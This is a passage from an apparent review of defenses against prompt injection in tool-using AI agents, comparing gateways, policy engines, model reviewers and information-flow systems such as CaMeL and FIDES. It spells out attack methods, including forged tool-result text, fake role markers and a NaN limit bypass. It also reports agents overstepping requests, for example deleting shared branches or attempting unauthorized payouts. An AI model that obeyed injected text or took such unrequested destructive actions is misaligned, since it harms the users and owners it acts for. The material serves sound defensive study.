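Mellafe Zuvic also looked for such a check in the public source code of three common software packages for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. He recorded the version of each so that others can inspect the same code. All three had capability gating, but none had a check that runs by default between the model's call and its effect, tests the actual argument values, and denies whatever the policy doesn't allow.

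LangChain looks up the tool's name in a table and runs the tool with the model's arguments, usually after checking their shape. LangGraph does much the same. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists, and if it doesn't, returns a "not found" result to the model without raising a security alert. Stripe's toolkit matters most because it handles money. A developer can choose which actions the toolkit offers and restrict its API key, but within those limits the public code forwards the model's values for the amount, customer and payment.

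To show the consequence, he wrote a fixed tool call that changes a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. When he ran it through LangChain's normal path against a mock merchant, the account changed. ScopeGate denied the identical call because the new account wasn't on its list. A companion demonstration reproduced the gap in LlamaIndex.

These findings concern defaults in code that developers are supposed to build on, and any developer can add a check or a human approval step. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability in the formal sense. He tested no live service and couldn't inspect the server that Stripe runs remotely. The audit is one person's reading of particular versions, and later releases may differ.

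It is debatable how much blame framework developers deserve. LangChain's developers can't ship a finished policy because they don't know Omar's refund limit, but they could ship a default that blocks any tool that moves money until somebody supplies a policy.

The audit and Uchibeke's paper seem to disagree about LangChain's callbacks. Mellafe Zuvic describes them as a way to observe calls, and says their return value can't reliably block one. Uchibeke lists a LangChain callback as the enforcement point of an integration already in production. Both could be right, for instance if the callback stops the call by raising an error. Anyone who relies on such a hook should check that denied calls don't run.

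### ScopeGate's tests, and a bug

Mellafe Zuvic's fixed test suite contains 48 calls that ScopeGate should refuse, and it refused all of them. Their faults include look-alike letters, invisible characters, wrong data types, altered tool names, strange amounts and missing idempotency keys.

In an adaptive test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each denial. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate denied them all. Another nine calls were malformed, and two were harmless and allowed. In ten legitimate cases, split between two models, ScopeGate denied nothing it should have allowed.

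The zeros in the attack results are roughly what we'd expect from this design. Looking up an account on a list gives the same result however persuasive the email is, so the attacking model could succeed only by finding a programming error. A harmful call that the policy permits, such as the $150 refund, presumably wouldn't count as a bypass.

In tests of a simulated WhatsApp payment agent, glm-4.5-air and gpt-4o-mini each attempted an unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate denied all of them. In a companion sweep of 27 models, cheaper models did worse than flagship ones.

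The test used only ten legitimate calls, which is too few to be reassuring. A gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow all ten about 6% of the time. An operator would want to run a few weeks of ordinary traffic through the gate before relying on it.

The suite also exposed a real bug in an earlier prototype. The natural way to write a spending limit is this:

```python
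if amount > ceiling:
    deny()
```

NaN, short for "not a number", is a special numeric value, and any greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. A check that denies amounts greater than 200 therefore lets a call with NaN through. The corrected version allows an amount only if it is finite and lies between zero and the ceiling, so it rejects NaN. The 0 of 48 result therefore describes the program after its author had fixed a fault revealed by the same tests.

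A payment provider would probably reject a refund of NaN dollars anyway, but the bug shows that "deterministic" only means that the program gives the same answer every time. An attacker who finds a wrong answer can exploit it as often as he likes, whereas a trick that fools a model may work only occasionally. However, changing one line fixed the bug for good, and anyone can test the fix, while nobody can repair a model's judgment that way.

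### The Open Agent Passport

Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport applies the same idea and is meant to work across many agent frameworks. He founded the company that develops it, and his two papers on it are single-author preprints.

The passport is a signed record of an agent's identity, the kinds of action it may take, and its limits. Separate policy packs contain the rules for each kind of action. Before a tool runs, the framework pauses and sends the call to a policy engine. The engine first confirms that the passport is active and covers this action. It then finds the matching policy pack, checks that the agent's identity has been verified as thoroughly as the pack requires, and applies the pack's rules. If the passport is invalid or the pack is missing, the engine denies the call. Every decision goes into a signed log.

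The specification also has a third outcome, ESCALATE, which sends the call to a person. The March 2026 implementation didn't yet support it. Excluding network time, the online version took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

Uchibeke's sample pack for refunds requires an amount, a currency and a reason code. It denies the call if the amount exceeds the passport's limit or if the currency or reason code isn't on its lists. His sample passport allows up to $5,000 per transaction. If Omar gave the support agent that limit and permission to make refunds, the attacker's $900 would pass with any accepted reason code, because the sample pack has no rule about where the money goes. Other packs do restrict recipients, so such a rule would be easy to add. The amount rule also has the same form as the comparison that let NaN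 through in ScopeGate's prototype, so it relies on the pack's type check to reject such values.

The engine evaluates each call separately, so a series of small refunds could add up to a large theft. Uchibeke acknowledges this and has drafted rules that keep running totals.

His March paper describes a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into making transfers. Attackers succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy, which allowed payments to anyone, and in none of 879 under a restrictive policy, which allowed no payments at all. The comparison shows very little, because under the restrictive policy the agent could not have paid even a legitimate recipient.

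A follow-up, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), is much more informative. It replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest on 14 models in a simulated bank, with and without the check. The models included recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The useful results come from three levels where the policy allowed payments to only some recipients.

| Result at those three levels | Model alone | With the check |
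|---|---|---|
| Replays | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Replays with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |
| Replays with a payment to an allowed recipient | 28,380 | 25,370 |

The check let permitted payments through and denied 187 of the 25,640 transfer calls it examined, 148 of them because of the recipient. But even without the check, the models paid a forbidden recipient in only 0.18% of replays, and five of the 14 models never did. Those failures came from 24 of 790 contest sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. Counting by session, Uchibeke puts the upper bound on the check's failure rate at 0.38%.

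In 112 of the 140 failures, the attacker's message contained text formatted as a tool result, as if the bank's tool for verifying recipients had already approved the payee. This trick worked on seven of the 14 models. It had no effect on the check, which compared the actual recipient with the list and did not use the conversation. This is probably the best direct evidence for separating the decision from the model, because the attack worked by misleading the model about what the system had already checked.

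The study doesn't show how often the check would obstruct honest customers, since every message in it came from the contest. It also can't show that the 25,370 replays with permitted payments were harmless because, as Uchibeke says, the list establishes where the money went but not whether the person who asked was entitled to send it.

### Who has adopted the position

In September 2026, two authors from AWS and the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, worked with three AWS security specialists to publish guidance for companies that run agents. "The model is never the control," they write, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They call default denial when an agent invokes a tool the most critical pattern in agent security, and suggest the policy engines Cedar and Open Policy Agent to evaluate each call. AWS's *Agentic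 security*, the company's announcement of the guidance, says systems should authenticate and authorize every request independently and keep a traceable chain of authorization for every action.

Another AWS post describes a "security box" of deterministic controls around the agent and says that manipulating the model cannot bypass them. This is true only if every action passes through the box and the policy inside it forbids the harmful ones. AWS sells security services for agents, so it has a commercial interest in endorsing this design.

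OWASP reached a similar position earlier. In its 2025 entry on excessive agency, it tells developers to put authorization in downstream systems "rather than relying on an LLM to decide", and to check every request against policy. Excessive agency was sixth on the 2025 list. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that it is third in the 2026 edition, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. In the September announcement from OWASP (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommends assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled and putting enforceable controls around what it can do. OWASP has also taken over a donated Agent Control Standard, which is intended to extend its guidance to enforcement while agents run.

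OWASP's separate list of ten threats for agents includes tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privilege (OWASP, 2025). Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes tool misuse as using legitimate tools for harmful ends, for instance through manipulated tool outputs.

### What the model may still do

The model can still do most of the work. It can read Ann's email, find her order, compare a refund with a replacement, recommend one and draft the reply. If the gate denies a call, the model can explain why. The Open Agent Passport returns a reason with each denial so that the agent can report more than a generic error.

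The model can also refer a request for human review when the rules don't require it. Suppose Omar's policy requires his approval for refunds above $100. The model can't waive that requirement, but it can refer a $60 refund to him because the customer's story seems odd. An attacker who controls the model can suppress that referral, leaving only the rules to protect the shop. He could also make the model refer every request, which would waste Omar's time without moving any money.

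The SANS and AWS guidance gives the model slightly more influence. High-impact actions go to a person regardless of any confidence score, while low-impact actions with high confidence run unattended. If the model produces the score, an attacker may be able to raise it. That risk seems acceptable as long as fixed rules determine which actions count as low-impact and the policy would permit those actions anyway.

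Human approval brings back part of the original problem if Omar relies on the model's summary. An attacker who steered the model into proposing a refund can probably steer its explanation too, so the approval screen should take the order, amount and destination directly from the tool call. The model's stated reasoning needs the same caution. OWASP's *Input threats* treats it as more model output, which is useful for monitoring but may not reflect what the model actually computed. OWASP also recommends logging each action's parameters and the decision to permit or deny it, in storage that the agent can't modify.

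## The case for letting the model judge who has authority

ScopeGate allows a $40 refund to the original card on order 1182 whenever the agent proposes one. The refund is right if Omar told the agent to settle the day's complaints, but wrong if he only asked for a summary of them. ScopeGate can't distinguish these cases because the tool, the arguments and the principal are the same in both, and it never reads what Omar said.

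People who want a model to make this judgment usually start from cases like that one. Suresh Sridharan of Saviynt, which sells identity-security software, gave SC Media the example of a user who tells an agent to clean up his folders. The user might mean organize them or delete them, and Sridharan wants the gateway to detect the mismatch if the agent starts deleting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* has similar examples, adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent. One user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and it issued a command to delete them from the shared server, though he may have meant only the copies on his own machine. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name. An identity check would have passed both requests because each came from an authorized user.

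Strict rules also block legitimate work. Suppose Ann has closed the account behind her card and asks for the refund on a new one. ScopeGate blocks the refund because Omar's list contains only the original card. An experienced shop assistant would ask a few questions and pay. *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its models, says that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation". Anthropic mostly prefers to cultivate its models' judgment, as an employer does with senior professionals.

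According to the same passage, the case for rules is stronger when errors would be very harmful, when judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would reward manipulation. Ann's request arguably meets all three conditions, since a thief would also write that the old card is closed. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger for an agent's work in general than for payments.

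A more practical argument is that people loosen rules that keep interrupting them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing shell commands by June 2026. It counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed interpreters such as Python, which can delete files or send data anywhere. So the realistic alternative to a model's judgment may often be a rule that blocks very little.

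### Training a model to rank instructions

A model that judges authority needs a ranking of the sources of its instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper, compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It ranked four kinds of text from highest to lowest authority: the system message, in which the developer sets up the application; the user's messages; the model's own outputs; and tool results.

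An instruction from a lower level is "aligned" if it fits the higher-level ones. If the developer has set up a car-sales bot, for example, a request to speak Spanish is aligned and an order to sell a car for $1 is not. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

For aligned instructions, the researchers had a model write a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into pieces. They placed the pieces at different levels, then trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level text. To get examples with hostile web pages, they took existing records of a model browsing and trained a second model to insert instructions that would confuse the first. They kept the answer from before the insertion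 as the correct one.

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data. They left out jailbreaks, as well as injections through any tool except browsing, to see whether the training carried over to attacks it hadn't covered.

A model that never obeyed lower-level text would resist injection, but it would also ignore its users. Wallace and colleagues accepted that rule in two situations. If the developer has set a closed task, such as summarizing a text, the model should summarize whatever the user supplies without following any instructions in it. They also treated every instruction in web pages and tool results as misaligned, so the model should ignore those too.

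This rule doesn't fit Omar's inbox well. Emails reach the agent as tool results, so the model should not obey the attacker. But Ann's email is also a tool result, and Omar wants the agent to act on it. The sentence "Omar has approved a $900 refund" is a false statement of fact, and a ranking of instructions doesn't cover which statements the model should believe.

### How source labels reach the model

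Special tokens in the model's input mark where each message begins and what type it is. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, says that the application, not the model, always sets a message's role. An attacker who can only write text therefore can't choose the role, which makes it better evidence of authority than "role: owner" written in an email.

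The application can still give text the wrong authority. Wallace and colleagues observe that developers typically paste the text they want summarized into the same message as the instruction to summarize it. If Omar's software did that with email, the attacker's words would have the same authority as Omar's.

An attacker can also forge the markers. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a preprint, cites an attack called ChatInject that puts fake role markers in a tool's output so that the text seems to come from a more privileged source. Training makes it more serious when the model mistakes a forged marker for a real one, because the model has learned to give more weight to text under a privileged label. So the runtime has to neutralize these markers in incoming text, much as a reverse proxy has to remove identity headers from outside.

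Even a correct label identifies a position in the conversation, not a person. If Omar and Ann both type into the shop's chat window, both are labeled "user". OpenAI acknowledges that a model reached through its programming interface can't determine whether there is a user separate from the developer. For the model to treat Omar and Ann differently, the runtime has to identify each of them to the model, and it needs a credential to do that.

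### Two published orders of authority

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the order of authority they want their models to respect. The levels correspond roughly as follows.

| OpenAI's level | Source of the instructions | Nearest equivalent at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules that no message can override | Hard constraints |
| System | OpenAI, in its rules or in a system message | Anthropic's guidelines |
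| Developer | Whoever builds the application | Operator |
| User | Whoever uses it | User |
| Guideline | Defaults that context can override | Default behaviors |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted or untrusted text, the model's own messages | Search results, documents and other outside content |

This is the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec. UCSF's guide to OpenAI's documents, *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, links to a December 2025 edition and lists the same top four levels.

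Text at OpenAI's lowest level can acquire authority if someone higher up delegates it. In one of the document's examples, a user tells the agent to follow the security instructions on his company's wiki, but an attacker has added instructions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The agent should notice that an IT department would be unlikely to ask for this, and check with the user. The example supports using judgment, because a rule that trusted the wiki would let the attack through and a rule that ignored all instructions on web pages would block the user's task.

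Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets a looser order (Fortune, 2026). It defines a "principal" as anyone whose instructions the model should give weight to, and assigns that status by role in the conversation without requiring identity verification. The order "is not a strict hierarchy", because users keep some entitlements that operators can't remove, and the model may refuse unethical requests even from Anthropic. The model should treat instructions inside an email as information. It shouldn't follow them directly, but it should consider their presence when deciding what its principals would want.

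Some of this resembles ordinary access control. An operator can give users up to its own level of trust, and the model should be suspicious of unverified claims to speak for Anthropic. But Anthropic also lets an operator tell the model to trust what users say about their occupation. That seems reasonable for deciding how technical an answer to give someone who says she is a nurse, but it would be a terrible way to decide who can approve a refund.

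Both companies say their models don't always behave as these documents intend. Published training methods also lag behind the documents. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, a June 2026 preprint, reports that no published method handles more than three or four instruction levels. It proposes a method for five levels, with a training penalty that depends on how serious a violation is.

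### A second model that reviews each call

The other method leaves the main agent unchanged and gives the decision to a separate model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI separates the two. Training optimizes the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action should run.

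Anthropic introduced such a reviewer for Claude Code in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. The reviewer's job is to decide whether an action "matches what you asked for", according to the documentation quoted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026).

Fixed rules first let through read-only tools, edits inside the project folder, and anything the user has allowed in a sufficiently narrow rule. Other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision under instructions to err toward blocking. It reconsiders, with written reasoning, only if it decides to block.

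The reviewer compares the action with a list of block rules, then with exceptions to them, then with what the user authorized. Anthropic has it treat everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" doesn't authorize a fix. When the reviewer blocks a call, it gives the agent a reason so that the agent can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person decides instead.

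OpenAI's Codex, also a coding agent, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Its reviewer sees only requests that would otherwise have needed a person's approval, mostly requests to leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can look things up before deciding, as long as it changes nothing. If the reviewer denies an action, the user can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again.

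Saviynt sells a broader version, usually called intent-based authorization, in which a gateway weighs identity, intent, context and risk before it lets a request through. A lot depends on whose statement of intent the gateway uses. Omar's words are good evidence if the gateway has verified that they are his, and so is a purpose that an administrator wrote down beforehand. But if the agent states the intent, an agent steered by the attacker will describe the $900 refund as settling a complaint, which is no better evidence than the claim in the attacker's email. Some of what vendors call intent also doesn't require any understanding. One of Saviynt's examples in SC Media is a fixed rule that lets an agent update customers' contact details only during business hours.

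### Showing the reviewer less

The obvious objection is that a reviewer is also a language model, so if it reads the email that deceived the first model, the email may deceive it too. An attacker who knows about the reviewer can write an email designed to deceive both.

Anthropic handles this by keeping the email from the reviewer. Claude Code's reviewer sees the user's messages and the bare tool calls, but the system removes tool results and the agent's explanations. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action by claiming, for example, that the user had implicitly agreed to it. Anthropic wants the reviewer to "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". If a file contains an instruction for the agent to send its passwords to a web address, the reviewer never sees the file, but it can see that the user didn't ask for passwords to be sent anywhere.

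The drawback is that if the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, reads relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible updates, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. This gives it more evidence but also exposes it to more hostile text.

Anthropic has since restored some of the reviewer's context without the attacker's text. The reviewer now receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work, and is told whether the destination is public before the agent publishes code. These facts come from checks on the project and the destination rather than from the agent. In Omar's shop, the equivalent would be the price and payment record for order 1182, taken directly from the database.

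The call itself can still contain hostile text. If issue_refund had a free-text "reason" argument, the attacker could try to get "approved by Omar" into it, so the shop should hide that field from the reviewer.

When one agent delegates work to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the second agent's reviewer would treat the task as fully authorized. Anthropic therefore runs a check at delegation, while the system can still identify the task as an agent's choice.

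This approach relies on the user's messages being trustworthy. In a coding agent they usually are, because the user owns the work. But a support agent that talks to the public receives its user messages from strangers. If one of them is an attacker asking for a refund, a reviewer that sees only the user's messages and the tool calls would confirm that the refund matches the request. For a support agent, the reviewer needs to treat Omar's instructions as the authority and the customer's messages as claims, and the gateway has to verify who sent each message.

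### Sole judge or added check

How much damage a mistaken reviewer can do depends on its place in the system. There are at least three possibilities:

```text
sole judge:      run if the reviewer approves
stand-in:        run if the rules allow it, or if the rules
                 say "ask" and the reviewer approves
added check:     run if the rules allow it
                 and the reviewer approves
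```

If the reviewer is the sole judge, anyone who deceives it can make any call the agent's tools permit. This version of the view conflicts directly with the gateway designs of Kodathala and Mellafe Zuvic.

In the two coding products, a model stands in for the human reviewer. OpenAI calls its version "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewer can't change the sandbox's settings, but its approval lets an action run that would otherwise have waited for a person. In a separate account of how it uses Codex internally, OpenAI says the reviewer can approve even high-risk actions if the user has authorized them sufficiently. The model also judges whether the user has done so. Trębacz and colleagues write that the design "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and they don't expect systems of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees.

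An operator can limit which actions the reviewer model decides on. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, which uses Claude Code, forbid the most dangerous commands outright and let the reviewer decide within those limits. Anthropic has also added a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the organization, that it designed the reviewer never to approve. This is weaker than a rule in the settings because a model still has to recognize that an action belongs in the category.

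An added reviewer can only deny a call or send it to a person. It is compatible with a gateway that decides, because every call that runs has already passed the gateway's rules. Even if an attacker completely deceives the reviewer, Omar is no worse off than with the gateway alone. The reviewer also complies with Mellafe Zuvic's ban on policy written by models, since it can't add an account to the list or raise a limit. However, it will sometimes refuse Ann's valid refund, and an attacker who can influence it might cause such refusals on purpose. Sending doubtful calls to Omar would be better for Ann than denying them.

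The $150 refund on a $40 kettle passed every stage of ScopeGate. A reviewer given Omar's instructions, the call and the order record would probably flag it. Omar could also write a rule against such refunds once somebody had thought of the problem, so an added reviewer is most useful against mistakes nobody has anticipated.

OpenAI describes how the model's judgment can also help set fixed rules. Before a long task, the agent and the user agree on a "scope of autonomy". The system records it with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time, partly so that the platform can enforce it. In the shop, the agent might propose refunds of up to $40 per order, to the original card, until six o'clock, and Omar would confirm or change those limits. This is an exception to Mellafe Zuvic's rule, because a model drafts the policy, but it seems reasonable if the agent drafts the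 scope before it opens any email and Omar actually reads it.

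## The case for tying authority to the task and the origin of data

Omar's role covers everything he might want done, and the agent has all of that authority in every task. A gateway that authorizes actions by role will therefore let the agent issue refunds even when Omar has only asked for a summary of the day's complaints.

A spending limit does little to confine an agent to its task. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent told to pay $100 shouldn't be allowed to pay $499 just because its payments are capped at $500. Under OAuth, a user can permit an application to make transfers, but can't limit it to transferring $100 to Bob. Finer permissions wouldn't solve this, because some of the values don't exist yet when the user grants permission. For example, no fixed limit can express "pay a quarter of my credit card balance", even though the instruction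 is precise.

On this view, an agent's authority should come from its task. Omar's request for a summary authorizes reading, and his request to refund order 1182 authorizes one refund. Authority should also depend on where each piece of data came from. Omar's words and the shop's order records may determine where money goes, but a stranger's email may not, even when the agent has to read it to do its job.

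The simplest way to limit an agent to a task is to list the permitted actions and resources in its token. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* tests tokens of this kind, but its researchers wrote the list for each task in advance. Omar won't write a list for every request, so a practical system needs another way to derive limits from what he asks for.

### CaMeL: a program written before anyone opens the email

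Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model plans the agent's work and never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but can't call tools.

CaMeL's privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable. The privileged model has already written the steps, so an injection in the email can't make it add one.

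This protects the sequence of steps but not the values that pass through them. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains that the original design protects these values by tagging each one with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns allow or deny.

Suppose Omar writes, "Find the email about order 1182 and send the refund it asks for," and the search finds the attacker's email. In simplified form, the program might be:

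```python
email = find_email("order 1182")
request = quarantined_model(
    "What amount and account does this email ask for?", email)
issue_refund("1182", request.amount, request.account)
```

By the last line, the interpreter holds these values:

| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Order number, "1182" | Omar's request | Trusted |
| Text of the email | A stranger, through the inbox | Untrusted |
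| Amount, 900 | The quarantined model's reading of the email | Untrusted |
| Account, "acct_7731" | The quarantined model's reading of the email | Untrusted |

If Omar's policy requires the amount and the account to come from him or from the order records, the call stops at the last line, before the payment provider receives anything. Even if the attacker has deceived the quarantined model, the model's answer still has the untrusted label. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of such systems, describes a similar case in which a recipient's address extracted from an email stays untrusted wherever the program sends it.

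ScopeGate would have blocked this refund too, but it also blocks Ann's refund to her new account. If Omar phones Ann and types the new account number into his request, CaMeL can allow the refund because the number came from him.

The tags that list who may read a piece of data limit where it can go. If only the shop's staff may read Ann's home address, the interpreter can block an email that would send it to a supplier.

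*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an early critique, objects to the use of Python because features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to prove how information moves through a program. It recommends a language designed for security.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

CaMeL fixes its plan before the work begins. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a system called FIDES. FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, and makes this safe with labels.

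Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. Anything the system derives from two pieces of data gets the stricter combination of their labels:

```text
integrity:  trusted + untrusted      ->  untrusted
readers:    {A, B, C} + {B, C, D}    ->  {B, C}
```

FIDES can then enforce two rules before a tool call. A call with serious consequences runs only if both the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted. A call that sends information runs only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second rule alone wouldn't prevent prompt injection, but it would stop an injection from leaking Ann's address to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

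The model's context also has a label. In a basic version of the system, opening the inbox makes the whole context untrusted, along with every decision the model makes afterwards. Omar's agent could therefore never issue a refund after reading an email.

FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data from the model. If a tool returns data less trusted than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as #read_emails_0. The model can pass that variable to another tool without seeing its contents. An operator can also relax the rule on arguments to let the agent forward untrusted text, as long as the decision to send it and the choice of recipient are trusted.

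When an agent needs to know what a message says, it can ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can let the agent act on it while still rejecting free text from the same message.

The formal guarantee covers data that moves directly from one place to another. Someone who can watch which tools the agent calls, and in what order, might still infer a little about confidential data. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would rule out most useful work.

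### Progent, PAuth and AgentCap: permission for one task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent's design unchanged and writes a temporary policy for it. A language model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls the task needs, with conditions on their arguments. The system denies every other call. As the agent gathers more information, the model can propose changes to the policy.

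A separate program called an SMT solver, which decides questions of formal logic, then compares the old policy with the new one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

```text
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

which means that it allows nothing the old policy forbade. Any other change needs approval. In the shop, the attacker's email might persuade the model to propose adding a refund to acct_7731. The solver would find that this widens the policy, and Omar would have to approve it. Letting a model draft the rules at all breaks Mellafe Zuvic's ban, though the draft can't widen the agent's authority unless somebody agrees.

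Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, moves the check to the services that the agent calls. The user signs the text of the task, and each service receives a copy. A language model at the service translates the task into code. Ordinary software then extracts a "slice" from that code, which describes the call this service should expect and how to compute each argument.

In the main example, a user tells his agent to pay a quarter of his Citi credit card balance from his Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 in a signed "envelope" that also records which request produced the number. Chase verifies Citi's signature, divides the balance by four, and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user first.

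This result holds even if the agent is completely compromised, because the agent can't forge the user's signature or Citi's. The translating model never reads web pages or email, so an injection can't reach it. The drawbacks are that every service has to run a language model and can read the user's whole task.

AgentCap, described by Suresh and Gao in *AGENTCAP* (2026), issues a signed token for each call. In their sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. To get a token, the agent must declare a purpose from an approved list. Suresh and Gao acknowledge that this declaration proves nothing about what the agent is doing, because the model chooses the purpose.

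The check on arguments does more. The policy marks certain arguments, such as a payment's recipient, as protected. AgentCap records which values appeared in which sources, and it rejects a protected value that appeared only in untrusted text. An account number that occurs only in the attacker's email fails. If Omar typed the same number himself, it passes even though it also appears in an email. (AgentCap's tokens can also pass from one agent to another with narrower limits.)

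### What the tests found

Most of the evidence comes from the AgentDojo benchmark, whose 97 user tasks cover banking, travel, Slack and office work. The designers of three systems report these results on it.

| System and model | Attack success without the defense | Attack success with it | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 152 attacks | 0 attacks | From 84% to 50% |
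| Progent, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | Down 3.1 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | Down 7.2 points |

The rows aren't a ranking of the systems, because each team set up its own runs. Even the undefended GPT-4o agent gave different results in the Progent and AgentCap tests. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, so the 2025 results for FIDES and Progent are weak evidence of how often these attacks would succeed against current models.

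The completion figures for FIDES are averages over the four areas. Costa and colleagues emphasize a more flattering comparison, in which FIDES completes 8 percentage points more of the tasks than a basic agent under the same security rules. That comparison fairly shows that hiding data in variables helps, but an operator deciding whether to adopt the system would care about the fall from 84% to 50%. A better model narrows the gap. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 and 41% with GPT-4o.

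The labels in that test were also unusually good. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every attack. Omar would have to guess which fields an attacker might reach.

Progent's 1.0% attack success rate comes from a setting that automatically approves every expansion of the policy, which Shi and colleagues chose to imitate a careless user. The rate is impressive for that setting, but the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to it, so it mostly measures how well GPT-4o wrote policies. 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the first policy was frozen for the whole task, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of the updates needed approval. On ASB, another benchmark, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%.

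Suresh and Gao reran Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and got less favorable results. Progent completed 68.0% of tasks without attacks and 59.6% under attack, while AgentCap completed 78.4% and 74.9%. They found that Progent's generated policies often allowed only the argument values that the model had anticipated. The comparison was made by a competitor and relies on single runs.

AgentCap had an advantage in that comparison because its developers wrote the policies by hand after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, though they froze the policies before testing. On InjecAgent, a third benchmark, AgentCap reduced attack success from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4. Completion of clean tasks fell by 11.7 points with GPT-4o and 5.9 points with GPT-5.4. Some of the attacks that still worked with GPT-4o only aimed to change what the agent wrote to the user.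 Others used an argument the policy didn't protect or a field that nobody had labeled.

Sharma and colleagues built their own benchmark from AgentDojo, with 100 tasks and 634 calls that the tasks didn't justify. PAuth stopped all 634 by asking the user about them. It also asked about 29 of the 100 legitimate tasks, because they left out a value or told the agent to look it up. After the researchers added the missing details to those tasks, PAuth let all 100 run without asking. In practice, someone has to supply those details, and the user has to check them before signing.

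*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest. But Shi and colleagues list reduced utility among CaMeL's drawbacks. *ToolFence* (2026) adapted CaMeL's official code to its own AgentDojo tests and found it significantly slower than simple filters and prompts. Among CaMeL's successors, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* deals with injections that cross from one agent to another, and *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the program before it runs.

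### Tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text

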